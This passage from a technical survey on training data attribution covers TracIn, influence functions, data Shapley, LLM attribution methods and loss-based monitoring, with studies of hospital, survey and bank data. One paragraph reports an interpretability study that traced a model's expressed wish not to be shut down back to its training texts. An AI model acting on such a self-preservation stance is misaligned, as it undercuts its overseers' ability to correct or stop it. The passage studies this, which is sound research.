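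The ideal version requires knowing the test case during training, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, calls its assumption of one example per step unrealistic. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate it. A step of gradient descent on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the test loss falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta)$. Since nobody stores the parameters after every step, the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

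$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

The score is positive when the two gradients mostly point the same way. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. On a small digit classifier, the gradient approximation had a 0.978 correlation with the actual change in loss at each step. Checkpoints from the middle of training were more informative than the last one, because the gradients become tiny once the loss levels off.

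TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has finished. It also assigns influence to both copies of an image that appears twice in the training data. Influence functions can give both copies a score near zero, even if together they caused the mistake, because removing only one may change nothing.

### TracIn on the two-feature model

Suppose the model $f = w_1c + w_2s$ starts with both weights at zero and has no penalty. With squared loss, the gradient for a row is $-2(y-f)(c,s)$, which at the start is $-2y(c,s)$. The conflicting test case $(1,-1)$ and the agreeing training row $(1,1)$, both with label 1, have gradients $(-2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, whose dot product is zero. Training on this row lowers the test loss by increasing the weight on $c$ and raises it equally by increasing the weight on $s$. A conflicting training row $(1,-1)$ with label 1 scores $+8\eta$.

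The cancellation depends on the two features having the same scale. If the shortcut takes the values +2 and −2 instead, the agreeing row is $(1,2)$, the conflicting test case is $(1,-2)$, and the score is $4\eta(1-4) = -12\eta$. The full set of first-step scores is:

| Shortcut values | Training row | Agreeing test case | Conflicting test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | Agreeing | +8η | 0 |
| +1, −1 | Conflicting | 0 | +8η |
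| +2, −2 | Agreeing | +20η | −12η |
| +2, −2 | Conflicting | −12η | +20η |

Further training doesn't remove the cancellation. If the training data contain only agreeing rows and the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, the two weights rise together until both reach 0.5, which gives the half-reliant model of the previous section. The prediction for the conflicting case is 0 throughout training, so the loss stays at 1 and TracIn has no change to divide among the training rows. TracIn misses the shortcut because every row raises both weights equally. The Shapley values on the loss do expose the shortcut, giving it a share of +1.0, because they divide the loss among features.

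With the larger shortcut, training on agreeing rows ends at $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.4$. The prediction for the conflicting case is −0.6, and its loss has risen from 1 to 2.56. TracIn divides this rise of 1.56 among the agreeing rows and gives them all the same negative score, so the ranking doesn't single out any row. Someone still has to examine these rows to find what they have in common.

Anyone who already suspects the shortcut can do better by attributing the reliance itself. With shortcut values of +1 and −1, this reliance is measured by the difference between the model's outputs for $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which is $2w_2$. A first step on an agreeing row raises this difference by $4\eta$, and a first step on a conflicting row lowers it by $4\eta$. Although this is output attribution and needs no correct label for the test case, it finds the source of the reliance even where the loss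 attribution is zero.

### Data Shapley

In data Shapley, the players are the training examples, and the value function $V(S)$ is the held-out performance of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling random orders, as SAGE does, but they add training examples instead of revealing features, and retrain the model after each addition. Late additions make little difference, so once performance is close enough to the full model's, the algorithm stops retraining and gives the remaining examples in that order zero credit.

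Unlike leaving out one example, this procedure also measures what an example contributes when most of the others are missing, so an example's value doesn't drop to zero just because the data contain a copy of it. But it requires a lot of retraining. With 1,000 training examples, a single order can take up to 1,000 training runs if the procedure doesn't stop early.

An example with a positive value improves performance on average, and one with a negative value worsens it. If performance is minus the total loss on the held-out cases, an example's value is the sum of its values for the individual cases. Examples that teach the shortcut can therefore get high values if nearly all of the held-out cases agree with the shortcut, so it can look helpful, as it can with SAGE.

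*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by treating the examples used in each gradient update as the players. The values for all updates add up to the total fall in the loss. With a linear approximation of each update's effect, an example's contribution is the same whichever other examples are already included, so its Shapley value is its TracIn term. The method must compute these values during training, so, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, it needs the held-out cases before training starts. An engineer who discovers a mistake after release can't supply that case in time.

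| | Influence function | TracIn | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How would the test loss change if this example had slightly more weight? | How much did training steps on this example lower the test loss? | How much does this example add to performance, averaged over subsets of the data? |
| Main assumptions | Smooth loss with one minimum, which training has reached | Small gradient-descent steps, and checkpoints that represent the steps between them | Enough training runs to separate an example's effect from random variation |
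| Cost | One calculation with the Hessian per test case, and one gradient per training example | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Many training runs |
| Positive score | Harmful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Negative score | Helpful | Harmful | Harmful |

### When explaining the loss changes nothing

For a classifier with two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct label and let the margin $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log odds. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, so by the chain rule

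$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla m.$$

In the influence function, the gradient of the test loss is the only factor that depends on the quantity being explained. Replacing the loss with the margin therefore divides every training example's score by $-(1-p)$, which reverses the signs and rescales the scores but keeps the examples in the same order by magnitude. The model's output is the log odds of a fixed class, such as arthritis, which equals $m$ or $-m$ depending on the label. Someone who has an influence ranking for the output and knows the correct label can therefore work out the ranking for the loss without computing anything new.

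The same holds for TracIn at a single checkpoint. In the two-feature model with shortcut values of +2 and −2, a first step on an agreeing row lowers the output for the conflicting case by $6\eta$ and raises the loss by $12\eta$. Over several checkpoints the equivalence is only approximate because $1-p$ changes during training, so attributing the loss gives more weight to checkpoints where the model got the test case badly wrong.

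With three or more classes, the result depends on which output one explains. The log odds of the correct class give the same ranking of training examples as the loss, but people usually explain the predicted class, which differs from the correct class when the model makes a mistake. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) computes the loss on the model's predicted label, so it attributes the output rather than the error. A positive score there means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

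### When it matters

The choice between attributing the loss and attributing the output matters when scores are summed over many test cases, because cross-entropy loss weights each case by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. A case with $p = 0.1$ counts 90 times as much as one with $p = 0.99$. With squared loss, the weight is proportional to the error $y - f$.

Once the two-feature model with shortcut values of +2 and −2 has fitted the agreeing rows exactly, a training step on a conflicting row moves the output for an agreeing test case $9.6\eta$ away from the label and the output for a conflicting test case $16\eta$ towards it. If 90% of the test cases agree and every case counts equally, the average movement towards the label is $-7.0\eta$, so the row looks harmful even though it would correct the shortcut. But the agreeing cases have no error, so a small change in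 their outputs has almost no effect on their loss. The loss on a conflicting case falls by $51.2\eta$, so the average loss over the test set falls by $5.1\eta$ and the row looks helpful when measured by loss.

This advantage appears only once the model has learned the agreeing cases. At the start of training, the model is equally wrong about every case, and the conflicting row's average loss score is $-8.8\eta$, which also makes it look harmful. An engineer who used an early checkpoint to clean the data might delete the rows that could fix the problem. The advantage also shrinks when the alternative is to attribute outputs only on the model's mistakes. If the engineer uses the labels to select the conflicting cases and attributes their outputs, the row gets $+16\eta$ and again looks helpful.

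Data Shapley isn't a first-order method, so the loss and the margin can rank training examples differently even for a single test case. Suppose there are three training examples, A, B and C, and C is mislabelled. Training on A alone gives a margin of 5, and training on B alone gives 3. Adding C to the training set lowers these margins to −2 and −1. A has the higher average margin, so it gets the higher Shapley value when the values are computed from the margin. But B gets the higher value when they are computed from the negative loss, because the loss is nearly the same at margins of 5 and 3 but differs by 0.81 between −2 and −1.

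### How accurate are influence functions in deep networks?

Koh and Liang tested their estimates against actual retraining and found a close match for logistic regression. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86 for a neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not fully converged.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't extend to larger networks. They compared how influence functions and retraining rank the most influential training examples, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On digit images, the correlation was 0.87 for a network of the same small size but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. It also fell on a tiny flower dataset where they could compute the exact Hessian, so approximating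 the Hessian can't be the only problem. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and training another network without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it from 0.97 to 0.51.

The results also depended on the test case. Basu and colleagues compared the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, for 11 combinations of dataset and network trained with weight decay. The rank correlation was higher for the high-loss image in nine of them. This is mildly encouraging for error attribution, which has to explain mistakes, but the comparison used only one image of each kind per network.

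On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining results there as well, because training the original model for two more passes through the data, with no images removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. Removing a single training image is unlikely to change the loss by nearly that much.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence functions often fail to predict retraining but argue that they accurately answer a different question. They identify five reasons for the mismatch:

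- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.
- The influence function approximates a curve by a straight line.
- Software only approximates the calculation with the inverse Hessian.

The straight-line and software errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences for most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested. According to them, influence functions are a good approximation of the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response function.

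Whether this is enough to justify using influence functions depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to find the examples that support a mistake in the current model may only need to know about small changes to that model. But if the plan is to delete those examples and retrain, the engineer needs to know what the new model will do, and a good match to the proximal response doesn't establish that.

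### Influence when training is random

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. On this view, a low correlation with a single retraining run isn't evidence that an attribution method is wrong. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution only slightly, and it can take many runs to see the shift through the random variation.

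Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming convexity. Unrolled differentiation follows a whole training run and calculates how a slightly different weight on one example would have changed each step. They prove that if training continues long enough and settles at a local minimum, the result converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the training loss is flat. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learning rate shrinks suitably and that training approaches the minimum fast enough. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training.

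Influence functions miss the component in flat directions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this component hardly mattered in the tasks they tested, but it could matter when a shortcut is perfect. If the training data contain only agreeing rows, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves every training prediction unchanged, so this direction is flat. It is also the only direction that affects the prediction for a conflicting case. The final balance between the real sign and the shortcut depends on the starting weights and the scales of the features, and influence functions give every training row a score of zero. That score correctly predicts the effect of removing a single row, but it doesn't help anyone find the shortcut.

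The theorem concerns small changes in an example's weight, and larger changes may have different effects. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) argues that even a small change in the data can send training to another minimum, which no calculation around the current one can predict. For networks with flat directions, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) instead uses a Bayesian influence function, which is well defined at any point in training and agrees with the classical one on large datasets when the classical assumptions hold.

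### Errors in methods that follow training

TracIn doesn't assume that training has converged, but it does assume plain gradient descent. Most modern models train with the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. TracIn also counts only the immediate effect of each step and ignores how later steps amplify or undo it.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much the optimizer mismatch affects attribution accuracy. They used a method related to TracIn that, unlike TracIn, tracks how each step's effect carries through later training. They compared its estimates with reruns of the same training that left one example out of a single step, which removes most of the randomness that affected earlier tests. For GPT-2, a small language model, at the highest learning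 rate they tried, the formula for plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the reruns, while a version that follows AdamW's updates reached 0.73.

Even after correcting for the optimizer, the correlation was only 0.09 for a small image network with a high learning rate, compared with 0.79 when the learning rate was 100 times lower. Each training step adds error from the straight-line approximation, and this error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the rest of the run. Estimates are therefore least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long training run, which may be when it learned the shortcut.

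*MAGIC* shows that much greater accuracy is possible. Researchers often evaluate attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results across models trained on many random subsets of the data. *MAGIC* had an LDS near 1.0 when the subsets left out 1% of the data, while competing methods scored below 0.4. Its accuracy fell when the subsets left out 20%, because the effect of removing that much data is no longer close to linear.

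### Methods for large language models

Language models can have billions of parameters, so current methods approximate the Hessian, compress the gradients, or both. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test traced a response in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise irrelevant, while for the largest model, the most influential texts shared themes such as survival.

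The number explained there is the probability of a given response, which determines the loss on that response. If the response is the model's own, the calculation is output attribution. Attributing an error would require the loss on a correct response that the model failed to give.

Accuracy remains modest at this scale. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on many subsets of four datasets. The average LDS, where 100 is perfect, was 11 for TracIn, 18 for LoGra, which approximates influence functions with compressed gradients, and 26 for their own method, AirRep. AirRep trains a separate text encoder to predict which subsets lower the test loss. Once trained, it is about 80 times faster than the gradient methods, but preparing it took about 10,000 fine-tuning runs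 on small subsets. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) instead reduces computation by using only the model's final layer, with no backward pass to compute gradients.

A high score on such a test shows that a method predicts changes in the loss, but not that the examples it finds contain the property someone is looking for. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether three approximate influence methods find such examples. They trained pairs of language models, one on a full set of texts and one on the same texts without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Comparing the two let them check that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. On average, the examples that the methods ranked highest were relevant, but they did not always contain the property,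 and the kind of relevance varied with the task, the model and the method.

The loss on a sentence depends on everything in it, so Sindlinger and colleagues also subtracted each training example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one that differed only in the property being studied. The same subtraction would also work for a shortcut. In the two-feature model with shortcut values of +1 and −1, an agreeing row has a TracIn score of zero on the conflicting case and $+8\eta$ on the agreeing case, so the difference between the cases shows an effect that is missing from the score on the mistake alone.

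## Evidence from hospital, survey and bank data

Tabular data are convenient for testing loss attributions because every feature is a named column. A researcher can corrupt one column and check whether the attributions identify it. Three studies did this with hospital, survey and bank records. In all three, the model received the corrupted data only after training, so it had not learned anything wrong, which limits the studies as evidence about shortcuts.

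### Predicting how long operations take

*Explainable AI for Trees* tested loss attributions on a model that predicts how long a surgical patient will spend in the operating room, which could help hospitals schedule surgery. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016, with 2,185 features that included diagnosis codes, the type and location of the procedure, and words from free-text notes. The researchers trained the model, a large set of decision trees, on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it. Since the procedures were over, the actual time in the operating room was known for every one.

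The researchers used loss SHAP to divide the squared error on each procedure among the features, and plotted each feature's share over time. A positive share means the feature raised the loss.

To imitate a common software bug, they swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The model's overall error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures, did not reveal the swap, but the plot for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive values. The two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures, so even a large increase in their error was hidden by the average's ordinary variation. For example, if the rooms handled 2% of procedures and their error rose by half, the overall error would rise by only about 1%.

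Output attributions would probably have missed the swap too. Suppose procedures in room 6 last 30 minutes longer than average, procedures in room 13 last 30 minutes less than average, and the model has learned both facts. Before the swap, using the label "room 6" lowers the squared error from 900 to zero. After the swap, a procedure labelled "room 6" takes place in room 13, so using the label raises the squared error from 900 to 3,600. The room's output attribution is +30 minutes in both cases. If the two rooms are equally busy, the number of procedures with each label doesn't change either, so monitoring each feature's statistics separately wouldn't reveal the swap. Checking combinations of features might, because the kinds of surgery recorded for room 6 would suddenly change.

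The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the loss share of the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply. The affected procedures all came from one hospital, and their anaesthesia type field was blank. The hospital's record system normally filled in this field when a clinician completed an anaesthesia start note, but a temporary configuration fault had stopped it from doing so. The researchers had not noticed the fault when they cleaned the data.

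The other problem developed gradually. One feature records whether the patient is having an atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by burning or freezing heart tissue. This feature lowered the loss at first, but it helped less over time and was raising the loss by the end. The hospital had started using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue, which is quicker than burning it point by point. It had also adopted better burning catheters and brought in specialised staff, so ablations took less time than they had in the model's training data. A test comparing early and late ablations gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still below 10⁻¹⁴ when multiplied by 2,185 to allow for the number of features someone might have tested.

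The ablation example shows most clearly what the labels add. Output attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so they would be the same whether an ablation took two hours or three. No method that ignores the actual durations could have found that they had changed. A simple count of missing values, which needs no labels, would have revealed the blank anaesthesia field.

The study compared loss attributions only with the overall loss, but a hospital that has the labels could also plot the average error for procedures in room 6, or for ablations. These plots don't require Shapley values and would probably have revealed both problems. Loss SHAP is more useful when several features tend to occur together, or when a feature is a number that doesn't divide the cases into obvious groups. The study also didn't measure how often the plots led to false alarms, and some of the 2,185 plots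 will look odd by chance.

### Recording weight in pounds

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) compared loss and output attributions directly. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects health data from a sample of Americans in two-year cycles. They trained a model to predict mortality on the five cycles from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on the three cycles from 2009 to 2014. In the last two test cycles, they converted weight from kilograms to pounds without indicating the change in the model's input, so a 70-kilogram person appeared to weigh 154 kilograms.

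The fault had little effect on performance, lowering the AUC from 0.868 to 0.860. The output attributions for the two altered cycles were skewed but had the same general shape as in the training data. Chen and colleagues think the fault might have been hard to spot if they hadn't coloured the points by cycle. The fault was clearer in the loss attributions for people who had died, because the false weights greatly increased the loss for many of them.

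For people who had survived, however, the loss attributions didn't clearly show the fault. The model predicts lower risk for people with higher weights, so the false weights raised the predicted chance of survival. This increased the loss for people who died and reduced it for those who survived.

Averaging over everyone could therefore hide the fault. Suppose the false weight lowers a person's predicted risk of death from 20% to 10%. The loss rises by 0.69 if the person died and falls by 0.12 if the person survived. If one person in seven died, the two effects almost cancel. Like the half-reliant model discussed earlier, this model can depend heavily on a misleading input even though the input's average effect on the loss is close to zero. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting the two groups separately.

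They also looked for naturally occurring changes. The output attributions for blood lead had similar shapes in the training and test data, but the loss attributions were much higher in the test data. As a check, they took the ten people in each dataset who had the largest loss attributions for blood lead and replaced their lead levels with the average. This showed that blood lead affected performance more in the test data. They concluded that a shift in blood lead helps explain why the model did worse on the later cycles.

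This is weaker evidence than the weight experiment. Ten people per dataset is a small sample, and the selection used the same scores that the check was meant to confirm. Overfitting could also explain the result. If the model had overfitted to the lead levels of the people in its training data, the loss attributions would be higher for new people even if the population had not changed. A comparison with people from 1999 to 2008 who were not in the training data would have distinguished overfitting from a change in the population.

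### Removing features and measuring the loss

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation test on 1,000 cases from the training data. They removed features one at a time, in the order given by an attribution method, by replacing each with its average value. If loss attributions are accurate, removing the features they mark as helpful should raise the loss, and removing those they mark as harmful should lower it.

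Both predictions held. Removing the features with the most negative loss attributions raised the loss far more than removing features according to their output attributions. Removing the features with positive loss attributions lowered the loss, whereas removing features according to their output attributions raised it, whether those features increased or decreased the prediction.

But the test measures the loss, and only the loss attributions used the labels. Anyone who has the labels can reverse the signs of the output attributions for the people who died and use them to guess which features are harmful.

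The method that Chen and colleagues used, DeepSHAP, does something very similar. It compares the case being explained, $x$, with other cases from the training data. For one such comparison case $b$, feature $i$'s share of the loss is

$$\phi_i^{\text{loss}} = \phi_i^{\text{output}} \cdot \frac{L(f(x),y) - L(f(b),y)}{f(x) - f(b)},$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $y$ is the label of $x$. The fraction is the same for every feature. With a single comparison case, loss attribution therefore puts the features in the same order as output attribution if the person survived, and in exactly the reverse order if the person died. DeepSHAP averages over many comparison cases (1,000 in this experiment), and because the fraction varies between them, the final order can differ. Still, output attributions with corrected signs would probably have done much better in the ablation test than the uncorrected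 ones did. The test shows that the labels are useful, but it doesn't establish that one has to attribute the loss in order to use them.

### Corrupted columns in bank data

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on marketing data from a Portuguese bank. They made three faulty versions of the test data. One increased the month by one, and the other two gave call durations in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Each fault reduced the model's accuracy. The SAGE value for the month was much lower in the data with the wrong months than in correct validation data, and the value for call duration also changed noticeably when the units changed.

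Unlike the room swap, these faults were visible in the overall performance, so SAGE helped only by showing which column was responsible. The duration faults would also have been easy to find without labels, since they make every value 60 times too large or too small.

### Attributing a fall in performance to changes in the data

A model may do worse in a new place because its inputs are different or because the same inputs now go with different labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in performance between these two causes. This is also a form of error attribution, but it attributes the difference in loss between two datasets to changes in the data instead of to features, training examples or components.

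Let $P$ be the original data and $Q$ the new data, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in each. One can compare $R_P$ and $R_Q$ only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, in which an input with frequencies $p$ and $q$ in the two datasets has a weight proportional to $pq/(p+q)$. The increase in loss is then the sum of three parts:

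$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

- The first part is large if difficult inputs that the model saw in training have become more common.
- The second is large if the relation between inputs and labels has changed.
- The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

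In practice, nobody knows $p$ and $q$, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. They give the most weight to inputs that the classifier can't place confidently.

Suppose a model diagnoses arthritis using only the hospital tag. The tag conflicts with the true label in 10% of cases at the original hospital and 50% at a new one, so the error rate rises by 40 percentage points. If the decomposition uses both the real sign of disease and the tag as inputs, the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, because the sign still determines the label, and the second part is zero. Conflicting cases make up 20.6% of the shared distribution, so the first part is 10.6 points (20.6 − 10) and the third is 29.4 (50 − 20.6).

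If the tag is the only input, all 40 points now belong to the second part. At both hospitals, half of the radiographs have the tag, so the inputs have not changed, but the tag no longer predicts the label as well.

| Inputs used | Difficult familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign and tag | 10.6 | 0 | 29.4 |
| Tag only | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Both answers are correct, but they suggest different remedies. The remedy is to train on more conflicting cases when the model has both inputs, and to find a better feature when it has only the tag. A shortcut doesn't inherently belong to either category, so an engineer can't identify one just by seeing which part is largest.

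Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained one model on data from West Virginia, leaving out education. Its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of this fall to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Adding education as a feature raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

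For another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, the decomposition attributed poor performance on the general population mainly to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, the first part of the decomposition was larger. Giving older people more weight in the existing data was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

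Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, go further by using Shapley values to attribute the effects of changed inputs and changed relations to individual variables. They score each set of variables by how well a shift in those variables alone explains why performance changed more for some kinds of cases than for others.

One example is a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but only 53% for those with heart failure. The difference came mainly from the inputs. Comparing each variable's average was little help, because nearly all the averages differed between the two groups. The Shapley values singled out two diagnoses related to substance use. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, because more than 80% of its heart failure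 patients reported current or past substance use.

A model that predicts whether people have public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% accurate in Louisiana. The relation between inputs and labels differed between the two states, and income was the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a difference in the cost of living.

Neither method requires knowing which variables cause which, but Feng and colleagues have to assume how a shift in some variables affects the others. Both methods also require labels from the new population, but fewer than training a new model would.

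### When the labels arrive late or never

How long the labels take to arrive depends on the task. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as the patient leaves the room, but it has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient has been readmitted, and a mortality model may need years of follow-up. With delays that long, doctors might have acted on thousands of bad predictions before loss attributions showed that someone had entered weights in pounds.

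Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, raise this objection. They cite proofs that nobody can reliably estimate performance without labels if the data can change in arbitrary ways, because two hospitals can have the same inputs, and so get the same predictions, but have different labels. Estimation becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as an unchanged relation between inputs and labels, but that assumption would have been wrong for the heart ablations.

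Decker and colleagues propose a method that attributes an estimated change in a model's performance to the features without new labels. It first matches the new data to the original data using optimal transport, which pairs cases so that the total difference between them, measured by distance for example, is as small as possible. Each new case's closest match serves as an estimate of what the case would have looked like before the data changed. The method then reverses the change in some features while leaving it in others, and computes Shapley values from the results. If there are specks on a camera lens, for instance, this can show which of them affect the model. The result depends on the quality of the matching and on the assumptions behind the estimated loss.

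A simpler approach, which Amazon's and Google's machine learning platforms both offer, is to monitor output attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the distributions of output attributions on training data and new data, and calls a difference between them an explanation shift. According to the thesis, this indicates changes in a model's behaviour more sensitively than methods that compare only the data. But a change in behaviour and a fall in accuracy can each happen without the other. Decker and colleagues point out that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably indicates worse performance.

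Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that output attributions often stay stable while performance falls. They trained tree models on several datasets, added noise to the test data, and compared which features had the largest average SHAP values before and after. On a synthetic dataset, the noise reduced a random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but the top five features and their order stayed the same. On a crime dataset, however, the AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.811, and only one of the top three features remained in the top three.

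Zafar and colleagues also added noise to age and race in COMPAS, a dataset about people in the criminal justice system. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so someone checking that list would have had no reason to suspect age. The researchers needed the labels to discover the rise in false positives.

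A list of top features is a crude summary, and comparing the full distributions, as Mougan Navarro does, might have detected more of these changes. Zafar and colleagues instead combine SHAP with three other signals: a classifier trained to tell old data from new, an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence, and a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model. Their system raises an alert if any of the signals changes enough. It did so in all 22 tests, including one where the AUC stayed at 0.870, so an alert doesn't show whether performance has fallen. They acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms.

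Label-free monitoring is therefore most useful for deciding when to collect labels. A hospital could label a sample of recent cases whenever the inputs or output attributions change, then use the loss to check whether the change did any harm. It should also label some cases when nothing seems to have changed, because a change like the faster ablations may not show up in the inputs.

### From faulty inputs to learned shortcuts

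A wrongly recorded weight is bad data given to a model that had learned a reasonable rule, whereas a hospital tag is correct data that the model learned to use when it shouldn't. But in both cases, loss attributions can show a feature lowering the loss in one dataset and raising it in another. After the room swap, the label "room 6" pointed to the wrong duration, just as the tag points to the wrong diagnosis in a conflicting case. This gives some reason to expect that loss attributions will also reveal a shortcut once it no longer matches the labels.

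Error attributions don't show why a feature became harmful. A coding error, a real change in medical practice and a failed shortcut can all increase a feature's share of the loss. The researchers had to go back to the hospital to learn that the anaesthesia field was blank and that ablations had become faster. Changing the feature and observing the prediction wouldn't have identified the cause, because the model relies on the feature in all three cases.

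Loss attributions show a shortcut as helpful for as long as it works. The operating-room model may have learned one, because the time of day reduced its loss most just after 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning, when the hospitals schedule long elective surgeries. The model was using the clock to recognise long operations. It is debatable whether this counts as a shortcut, since the timetable is a real fact about the hospitals, but the rule would fail if they changed it. The loss attributions revealed that the model used the time of day, but explaining why this helped required knowledge of the timetable.

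Call duration in the bank data raises a similar problem. The bank learns the duration only after the call ends, so it can't use this feature to decide whom to call. SAGE drew attention to the feature when its units were wrong, but if the duration is correct and helps predict the outcome, SAGE will simply list it as useful.

The search was also easier in these studies than it would be for most shortcuts. The researchers knew which columns they had corrupted, so they knew which plots to look at, and only the anaesthesia and ablation problems surprised them. Each fault also had its own column. A hospital tag in an image has no such column, because it is a patch of pixels that may appear in different places.

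## Evidence from shortcuts planted in image and text classifiers

Researchers who plant a shortcut in a model's training data know what a good explanation of that model should show, and a model trained without the shortcut serves as a control.

Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify a coat or a dress in the lower half of an image, with a second picture in the upper half that always matched the label. A network trained with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half was 99.95% accurate on new images of the same kind but only 50.75% accurate, close to guessing, when the upper half was blank. A network trained with photographs of an aeroplane or a car there was 98.95% accurate when the upper half was blank. The clothes were easier to recognise than the vehicles, so this network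 did not rely on the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured reliance before they tested any explanation. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The images were hand radiographs sorted by the patient's stage of development, knee radiographs sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut indicated a single class. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. Using the spurious score, they confirmed that each spurious model relied on one of the shortcuts and that the normal models relied on none.

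### Heat maps of the tag and the blur

Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations in three ways:

- The known-shortcut measure takes an image that contains the shortcut and compares the spurious model's explanation with an ideal one that marks only the shortcut. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the shortcut and compares the explanations of the spurious and normal models. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only such images would get no warning.
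- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on an image that contains the shortcut. A high score is bad, because the explanation would also cast suspicion on a model that ignores the shortcut.

They tested four output attribution methods, all of which use gradients to produce a heat map of the image. To compare two maps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand radiographs were:

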